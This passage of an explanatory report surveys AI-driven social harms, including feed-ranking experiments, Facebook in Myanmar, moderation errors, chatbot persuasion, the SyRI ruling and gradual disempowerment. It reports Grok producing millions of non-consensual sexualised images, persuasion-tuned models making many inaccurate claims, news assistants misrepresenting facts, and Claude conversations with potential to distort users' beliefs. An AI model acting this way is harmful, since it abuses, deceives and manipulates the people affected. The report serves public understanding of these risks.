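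Feeds can create a loop in which users react to posts that match their politics, the software treats the reaction as a sign of interest, and they see more of the same. It is less clear whether feeds favour hostility itself. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A feed that promotes political posts would therefore spread hostile ones too, even if it did not rank them above moderate ones.

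### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment on 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign, and *Science* published the final version in 2025. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which looked for posts that expressed hatred of political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved such posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

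Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate this small shift to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. They measured the change the day after the experiment, so how long it lasted is unknown.

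In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either X's ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological one, and it favoured conservative content.

People who had used the chronological feed and switched to the ranked one moved to the right on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change. Each comparison involved only about 1,200 people, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

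Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed.

This may explain why users' attitudes did not measurably change when academics working with Meta moved tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users did spend less time on the platforms and saw different political content. The experiment tested only the effect of removing ranking for people who had used ranked feeds for years. Other researchers later pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, which may have made its ranked feed less harmful than usual.

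Together, the experiments show that ranking can shift some opinions by a few points. None measured votes, and the result for X in 2023 may not apply to other platforms or to X today.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Those experiments took place in a country with many other sources of news. In Myanmar in the mid-2010s, Facebook was many people's main or only way to use the internet. From August 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Officers and nationalist monks had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook.

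A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in Myanmar and that the company's response was slow and ineffective. That year Reuters found more than 1,000 posts and comments attacking Rohingya and other Muslims still online. In early 2015 only two people reviewing content for Facebook spoke Burmese. Facebook's translation software rendered a call to kill every Muslim in Myanmar as a sentence about not having a rainbow. The company accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough.

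Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) goes further and argues that Facebook's ranking actively promoted the hatred. It cites an internal Facebook document about a video of Wirathu, a monk known for attacking Muslims. According to the document, over 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had watched something else. This shows how the mechanism works, but the document dates from 2020, so it doesn't prove what the ranking did in 2017.

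Nobody has been able to separate the effect of Facebook's ranking on the violence in Myanmar from the effects of the posts themselves and decades of official persecution. The army planned the attacks and could have carried them out without Facebook. The UN mission complained that the company could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar, and called for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence. The evidence supports holding Facebook partly responsible for spreading incitement, but it doesn't show how many deaths a different feed would have prevented.

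### Lawful posts removed and incitement missed

Platforms find banned posts with classifiers, which are models trained on examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. A classifier gives each new post a score, and the platform hides or removes posts that score above a threshold. In a language with few labelled examples, a classifier may flag a word as extremist because the examples include too few of its ordinary uses, and it may miss a local insult that the examples don't include.

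People use the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", for terrorists but also for relatives who died in an air strike or an accident. Meta told its Oversight Board that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. According to internal documents reported by Politico in 2021, Facebook's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

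The probability threshold at which a platform hides a comment matters as much as the classifier that scores it. Meta normally hid a comment when its software put the probability that it was hostile at 80% or higher. The Wall Street Journal reported that after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered this threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. The change hid more abuse during a war, but also comments that the software rated as probably not hostile.

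Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries in which Meta removed or suppressed posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in October and November 2023. All but one concerned peaceful support for Palestinians. The group had asked users to send in examples, so the ratio cannot show how Meta treated the two sides overall. Still, the cases amount to more than a thousand apparent mistakes in two months. Human Rights Watch blamed vague policies, government requests and heavy reliance on automation.

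Meta's systems have also failed to block incitement to violence. In March 2022, more than three years after Facebook's admission about Myanmar, the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight adverts in Burmese that called for violence against Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before anyone saw them.

Reducing wrongful removals usually leaves more abuse online. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes, and it limited automatic enforcement mainly to serious violations. By spring, it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, along with a small rise in bullying and violent content. This change may be good for Americans whose jokes stay up, but it is worse for people facing organised incitement in a language Meta's staff don't read. Newer language models understand many more languages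 than the old classifiers did, which may narrow the gap between these groups. EU law requires large platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, but not for others such as Burmese and Amharic.

### Can a chatbot change political opinions?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest test so far. Researchers asked 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model that was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average.

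In the average condition, the chat moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for, compared with a control group. Talking to the model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after chats with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Giving AI models personal information about the participants added less than half a point to the models' persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but many of the facts were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o got this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

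The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy grows when someone tries to make a model as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. Under such conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts was no more convincing. They were more likely a by-product of making so many claims. Whatever the cause, a listener cannot check 22 claims during a nine-minute conversation.

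Safeguards at the big AI companies would not prevent such use. The researchers took a small open model that can run on a laptop and added a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were offered cash prizes and paid time to prepare. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words. The models seem to persuade better because they supply more information faster, and a campaign could use them to do this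 with thousands of voters at once.

### AI assistants as a source of news

A chatbot can also mislead people without being asked to persuade them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity's answers to news questions. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages.

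According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the assistants' answers about news had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

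A correct answer with a bad link could count as a significant problem, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. The 20% figure better indicates how often users got seriously wrong information. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for audiences, which gives them a reason to judge the answers harshly.

The assistants had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC test, though EBU warned against comparing the overall results directly. No study on this scale seems to have been done since, and the answers date from mid-2025, several generations of models ago. At the time, only 7% of people who read news online used assistants for it, and 15% of those under 25, according to a survey cited by EBU (2025). The quality of the answers and the number of people relying on them have probably changed a great deal.

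### From a test to an election

A change of opinion measured in a survey may not change how someone votes. Suppose ten million people vote and a campaign persuades 5% of them to complete a political chat. If 2% of those 500,000 decide to switch from the rival candidate, and 40% of those still feel that way a month later, the campaign gains 4,000 votes and its rival loses 4,000. This changes the gap between them by 0.08 percentage points, which matters only in an extremely close race.

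The hardest part of political persuasion may be getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt whether people would choose to sit through dense political arguments in ordinary life. Traditional campaigns have similar trouble. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

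Several researchers think fears about AI and misinformation are overstated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that false stories were already plentiful and few people wanted more of them, so cheaper production would make little difference. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been easy to produce without AI.

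These arguments are a good response to fears of a flood of fake articles and videos, but a weaker one to concerns about persuasion in conversation, because later experiments with chatbots found larger effects. In a study by Lin and colleagues (2025) during the 2024 US campaign, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video adverts tested in earlier elections. A company that owns a popular assistant would not need to recruit people for political chats, because hundreds of millions already ask chatbots questions every week. If it slanted the answers slightly, few users would notice. There is no proof that a company has swung an election this way, but it would be hard to detect.

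Overreacting to online manipulation also does harm. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign supporting the candidate who came first. The ruling cancelled the votes of more than nine million people, although nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed.

### Sexualised images as intimidation

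A fake picture can affect debate without deceiving anyone. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the generative model built into the platform, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the picture.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number at about three million images of men, women and children over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and applied the proportions to all 4.6 million that Grok had made. Its figure of 23,000 images of children is therefore based on about 100 images in the sample and could easily be off by a fifth.

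The group's definition included people in swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and some users had edited pictures of themselves, so these numbers do not measure how many images were illegal. But a large share of three million is still a lot of abuse, and most of it targeted women. In a separate sample, the research group AI Forensics found that 81% of the people Grok showed in minimal clothing appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. The victims included politicians such as Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, and one image showed Busch in a bikini with white fluid on her head (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

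Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January. Within days its developer, xAI, restricted image editing for all users (Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026)). Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, had already opened an investigation into X, but in February it concluded that it had no power to investigate xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, mentions findings that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

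The European Commission has not finished its own investigation either. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks its services create, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers of other AI systems must build in adequate safeguards against such use (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took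 effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the old ones. The ban does cover small sites that the Digital Services Act's strictest duties do not reach, but it will achieve little if nobody blocks or fines them. In Britain, Ofcom warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

There is good evidence that abuse of this kind makes women speak less. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, a critic of her government, became the target of a fake pornographic video in 2018. She later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted. In a survey for UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, published in 2021, 73% of the women journalists surveyed said they had experienced online violence. Thirty percent said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media, 20%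 by withdrawing from all online interaction, and about 2% by leaving journalism.

The survey covered threats and insults as well as images, and women who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to answer it. No study seems to have measured how many women gave up a political career because of AI-generated images. In 2024, however, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Women considering standing for office can see what happens to those who do, so the images may discourage many who never appear in one.

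### Uses of AI that can improve debate

The same abilities can make political arguments less hostile or better informed. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension worked without X's cooperation, and moving hostile posts down had no measurable effect on how much people used the site. Users could choose such a filter if platforms allowed it. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

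AI can also help a group find common ground. Tessler and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator for small groups discussing divisive British issues. Each member wrote an opinion privately. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group criticised the draft with the broadest predicted support, and the system then wrote a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

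The revised statements gave dissenters' criticism more weight than their numbers alone would have given it. But the mediator does not check facts, so a group whose members had all heard the same false claim could agree on a statement that repeats it.

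## How separate harms add up over time

A council closes its benefits phone line because people can still visit the office. Two years later it closes the office because they can apply online. Each decision saves money, may well be lawful, and looks minor because another route is still open. But a resident who can't use the website now has no way to apply, although nobody decided to exclude her.

Courts and officials usually assess whether each measure is proportionate on its own, so a series of measures can all pass and together leave people less protected. The UN human rights office calls this cumulative harm. It can grow when software learns from its own results, when many institutions rely on one model, when errors and data move between databases, or when the alternatives to a system disappear.

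### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers find more crime where they patrol, and the new records feed the next prediction. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model to show that this loop can keep sending police to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

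Their simplest model has one officer and two areas. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a visit to either area uncovers a crime 10% of the time, but the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B because police used to patrol A more. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer finds 60 crimes in about 600 visits to A and 40 in about 400 visits to B. The records now show 120 and 80, the same ratio as before. Because the new data seem to confirm the old, the software never corrects the imbalance, even though the areas are alike.

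A small real difference in crime between the areas makes the problem worse. If visits uncover crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the officer should divide her time almost equally. But Ensign and colleagues proved that she eventually goes only to B, because each extra crime she finds there makes another visit more likely.

They also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. It sent every patrol to an area that should have received 56.7% of them. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers propose discarding records in proportion to patrols. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they find there and only 10% of those they find in B. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split.

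These results come from mathematics and simulation, and the model leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols on crime. Field evidence from a randomised trial in Los Angeles is more reassuring. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when the PredPol software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Two of the three researchers had co-founded the company that sold PredPol. The analysts also worked from past records, so a feedback loop could have affected both methods without the trial detecting it.

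The same problem arises wherever an institution sees results only for the people it selected. Rotterdam's fraud model was trained on data about people the city had chosen to investigate, and a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Random checks, like those behind the new French benefits model, provide evidence that does not depend on earlier predictions.

### When ten lenders share one model

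Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to the same ten lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given applicant is one in ten billion, so almost certainly nobody is left without a loan. If they share one model, all ten refuse the same 10,000 people. There are 100,000 wrong refusals in both cases, and an auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

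Real institutions fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose statistical models screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. The model for each job was trained to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people played. The models turned down about 42% of applications, and employers usually rejected those applicants.

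Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the models rejected 4% for all ten. If every job had rejected the average share of applicants and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. One likely reason for the gap is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor result could count against them in every application they made during that time.

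Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what chance would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers.

When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. Real applicants apply for far fewer jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. The data don't show which rejections were mistaken, so the 4% is not a count of good applicants shut out.

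The company's overall figures also obscured unequal treatment in individual positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But about 11% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

Employers who choose different models may still reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have had weak CVs.

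Shared training data may be one reason different AI systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on the same data generally failed the same individuals more often. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects on this overlap. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a test for racial bias could miss it. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improving models mostly did not reduce the problem.

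### Does a shared model wrong the people it rejects?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that one employer's arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong an applicant. If a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, other applicants can still try managers who use different criteria. The moral problem begins when one model applies the same arbitrary rule across a whole sector and cuts people off from work or credit. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that serves employers well may not be justified if it shuts someone out almost everywhere. The same concern applies to models that treat racial groups equally, because the harm falls on individuals. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions.

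In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared models shut out more people than separate ones do. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one model or 90. Bias may also be easier to find when there is only one model to test.

They accept that separate models would help if employers hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but point out that this assumes extra jobs. The objection is often weaker for loans and bank accounts, since a bank can usually take on another good customer. It also weakens over time. If the same 100 people compete for 90 jobs every year, a shared model may leave out the same ten each time. With new, independent rankings each year, someone who missed out once would have a 90% chance of being hired the next year.

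Employers may also be worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate for each employer alone. If one firm misjudges a good candidate, the next firm no longer assesses that candidate independently.

### How a flag travels between databases

London's Gangs Matrix shows how far suspicion can spread. The Metropolitan Police created this list in 2012 for people it linked to gangs, and used a fixed scoring rule to label each person red, amber or green. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 40% of the 3,806 people on the list had a score of zero, which meant police had no record of their involvement in violence in the previous two years.

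The police shared the list with councils, housing associations and schools. Amnesty heard of a family who received a letter threatening eviction unless their son left his gang, although he had been dead for more than a year. In January 2017 an employee of Newham council, in east London, emailed an unredacted version naming 203 people to 44 recipients. Within months, rival gang members had photographs of it. The data protection regulator fined the council £145,000 but could not say whether the leak had contributed to violence in the area.

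The regulator found that some boroughs kept informal lists of people the police had removed from the matrix, and went on monitoring them. If a force shares a name with five organisations, and each independently has an 80% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that all five delete it is only 33%. The Met accepted in 2022 that it had operated the matrix unlawfully, and scrapped it in 2024.

Accurate data can also do harm when an institution uses it for a new purpose. Singapore's government promised to use data from its Covid app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under existing criminal law. The police had already sought it in a murder case. The government then passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime. A murder inquiry is a strong reason to look at such records, but people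 had joined on different terms. Some may refuse to join a similar app in the next epidemic, which would make it harder to control.

### When the other routes close

Indiana provides unusually good evidence that removing face-to-face help can reduce enrolment in benefits, even without AI. From 2007 the state replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online applications in about two thirds of its counties, under a contract with IBM. Wu and Meyer (2023) compared these counties with the rest and found that, a year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food aid, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid. The state cancelled the contract in 2009, but much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted.

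Closing offices can have a similar result even when people can still apply by other means. Deshpande and Li (2019) found that closures of US Social Security offices reduced the number of disability benefit recipients in surrounding areas by 16%, partly because of crowding at the remaining offices. Applicants with little education were among the worst affected.

Officials may not notice such losses in their own figures. In a 2018 survey by Britain's benefits department, 98% of Universal Credit claimants had applied online, but only 54% had managed it without help. Because the survey covered only claimants, it also left out people who gave up before making a claim. Officials who looked only at the 98% figure might conclude that hardly anyone needs another way to apply.

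Staff can also lose skills, which makes it harder to go back to working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found a growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of this drop. Still, a benefits office that automates its assessments could face the same difficulty, especially if its experienced caseworkers have left.

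Online services help many people, including those who work during office hours or live far from an office. A government can offer them and still pay for a staffed counter. As fewer people use the counter, its cost per visitor will rise, so officials who look only at that figure will eventually close it.

### Could small harms lead to a catastrophe?

Some researchers think that accumulating harms could threaten humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent machine with a slower route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the slower route to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up.

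In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have already weakened institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, and governments that have lost their citizens' trust cannot organise a response. There is good evidence for several of the individual harms, but much less evidence that they would reinforce one another in this way.

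Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence without a collapse or an AI that seeks power. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. Pay for work makes up about 60% of the US economy. If AI did most of the work, a state could live off taxes on AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. Paying everyone an income from those taxes would help, but it would also make people more dependent on a state that no longer needed them. People might remain rich and keep voting while their votes had less and less effect.

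Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of mind. The history of automated decisions partly supports this objection. Amsterdam and Sweden stopped using their models, and Australia refunded money it had collected for unlawful debts. But correction often took years and depended on courts, journalists and officials who could still understand the systems.

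In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since AI that reliably pursued people's interests could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans and give people more control over their situation. He also asks why societies could not deal with the problems as they emerged. Kulveit and colleagues answer that whoever holds back falls behind competitors, and that companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to influence the politicians and public opinion that might restrain them. Their answer is plausible, but it doesn't show that restraint will fail everywhere.

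### What would count as evidence of gradual erosion?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and no realistic way to restore it. Counting how many decisions AI makes is therefore not enough. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of income that goes to workers, how many major company decisions AI makes, and whether democratic processes still influence results. The table combines some of their ideas with tests suggested by the cases above.

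| What to measure | Evidence for erosion | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting mistakes | People wait longer each year, and errors survive in other databases | Waits get shorter, and corrections reach every copy |
| Withdrawing a system | The agency no longer has the staff or offices to replace it | The agency switches it off and enrolment recovers |
| Elections | New governments cannot change how automated services work | Voters' choices lead to visible changes |
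| Income | Workers' share falls, and people cannot secure other income | People keep their income through ownership or benefits they can defend |

The evidence from Indiana is mixed. The state was able to cancel its system, but Medicaid enrolment did not fully recover. A fall in workers' share of income would be ambiguous by itself, because people might own more company shares or vote for higher benefits.

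Some early evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or make value judgements and decisions for them. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for this, but the rate was rising. Users also tended to rate such conversations more highly, so a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse. The study measured the potential for harm, not whether anyone lost control of their life, and conversations about matters such as relationships provide little evidence about whether AI could lead governments to ignore voters.

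## How harms are discovered, challenged and prevented

A software error can go uncorrected for years because the people it affects don't know that software was involved. In most of the cases described so far, someone else noticed the problem first, usually a person with access to records or a contact inside the agency.

### How the scandals came to light

Records requests exposed several scoring systems. Rotterdam released far more than the other agencies journalists approached. In Britain the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain the benefits department's February 2024 analysis of bias in its model for benefit advances. Such a request works only if the agency has tested its system and agrees to release the results.

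In the Dutch childcare scandal, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The public learned of the memo only in 2020. By then, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws had spent more than two years on the story, with help from a lawyer who represented some of the parents.

Lawsuits can force agencies to answer questions, as in Arkansas, but an agency can end a lawsuit by giving one plaintiff what she wants. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her Robodebt in court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department cancelled the debt, which left nothing for the judge to decide. The lawyers had to start again with another client, Deanna Amato, and that case made the government concede.

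Public inquiries have the strongest powers, but they come late. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission reported more than three years after the government had abandoned income averaging.

### Why people seldom discover the harm alone

After studying AI for over a year, a British parliamentary committee concluded that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Even someone who knows that a model scored her has only her own result to judge it by. If a lender refuses 20% of women and 10% of equally reliable men, a researcher would need the results of about 200 women and 200 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

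Challenging a decision may also cost more than accepting it. The average Robodebt claim was about A$4,100, the cost of ten hours with a lawyer at A$410 an hour. Class actions and legal charities matter because they spread that cost over many people.

### SyRI, the Dutch fraud search

When campaigners brought the case that led to the best-known court ruling against a welfare algorithm, nobody could show how the system worked. The system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), searched linked government records for people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labour rules. Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2014, but officials had already been linking files for years. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they used water consumption to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities.

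The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a SyRI search worked. At least two public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister for a search. A processing agency then combined their records and replaced names and addresses with codes. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, education, pensions and past penalties.

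The software gave each person or address points for every risk indicator it found, with more points for rarer ones. One indicator was having several lock-up garages and registering multiple vehicles within a short time. The agency decoded the cases above a threshold and sent them to government analysts, who decided which deserved an investigation. The minister then sent the participating bodies a "risk report" on each case the analysts had selected, which they could use for two years. Nobody told the people concerned unless they asked.

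SyRI was a risk score, and the government called its model a simple decision tree. The court could not check this claim because the government kept the indicators and the model secret.

Authorities ran five projects under the 2014 law, all in what they called problem districts. In Rotterdam, the system flagged 1,263 addresses as suspicious, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that the city's mayor stopped one project because it "went too far", and that it was unclear whether the searches elsewhere had found any fraud.

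### Why SyRI failed the proportionality test

Civil rights groups and the country's largest trade union federation argued that SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They won on 5 February 2020, though the court accepted much of the government's case.

The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that its scale created a pressing need to act. They also rejected the argument that SyRI was useless, holding that a state need not prove in advance that such a tool works. This was generous to the government, because several searches had finished by then and the court could reasonably have required it to disclose what they had found.

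The Hague District Court found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, and it objected mainly to the system's secrecy. People who did not know the indicators could not defend themselves against a risk report, and nobody outside the government could check whether the model treated poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud. Human analysts reviewed each case, but their method was also secret.

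The court also found the law far too broad, writing that it was "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use. Each agency judged only whether its own records were needed, and no independent body checked before a search whether combining them all was proportionate. The government assessed the effect on privacy once, before the EU's current data protection law applied, and did not reassess it for each project.

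The ruling is narrower than many people assume. The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and they declined to order the government to publish the models or destroy the data. They left in place the rule that lets agencies share records, and said that risk profiles based on limited data and objective criteria can be lawful. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

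### What replaced SyRI

No single law or system replaced SyRI. The neighbourhood searches continued in another form, according to project plans that journalists obtained for Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*. Some searches used a risk model to flag addresses, and the reporters confirmed that the same model had played a part in the childcare scandal. In one city, officials looked for single mothers on welfare whose child's father was unknown and checked their homes. After months of such stories, the government said it would halt all these projects (Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*).

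A separate law on data sharing took effect on 1 March 2025. The coalition that had defeated SyRI called the bill "Super SyRI" (Privacy First, *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet*). The law covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering and complex care problems such as domestic violence (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). It allows the state to combine sensitive records on a large scale, but it isn't a general tool against welfare fraud.

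### A human rights impact assessment, step by step

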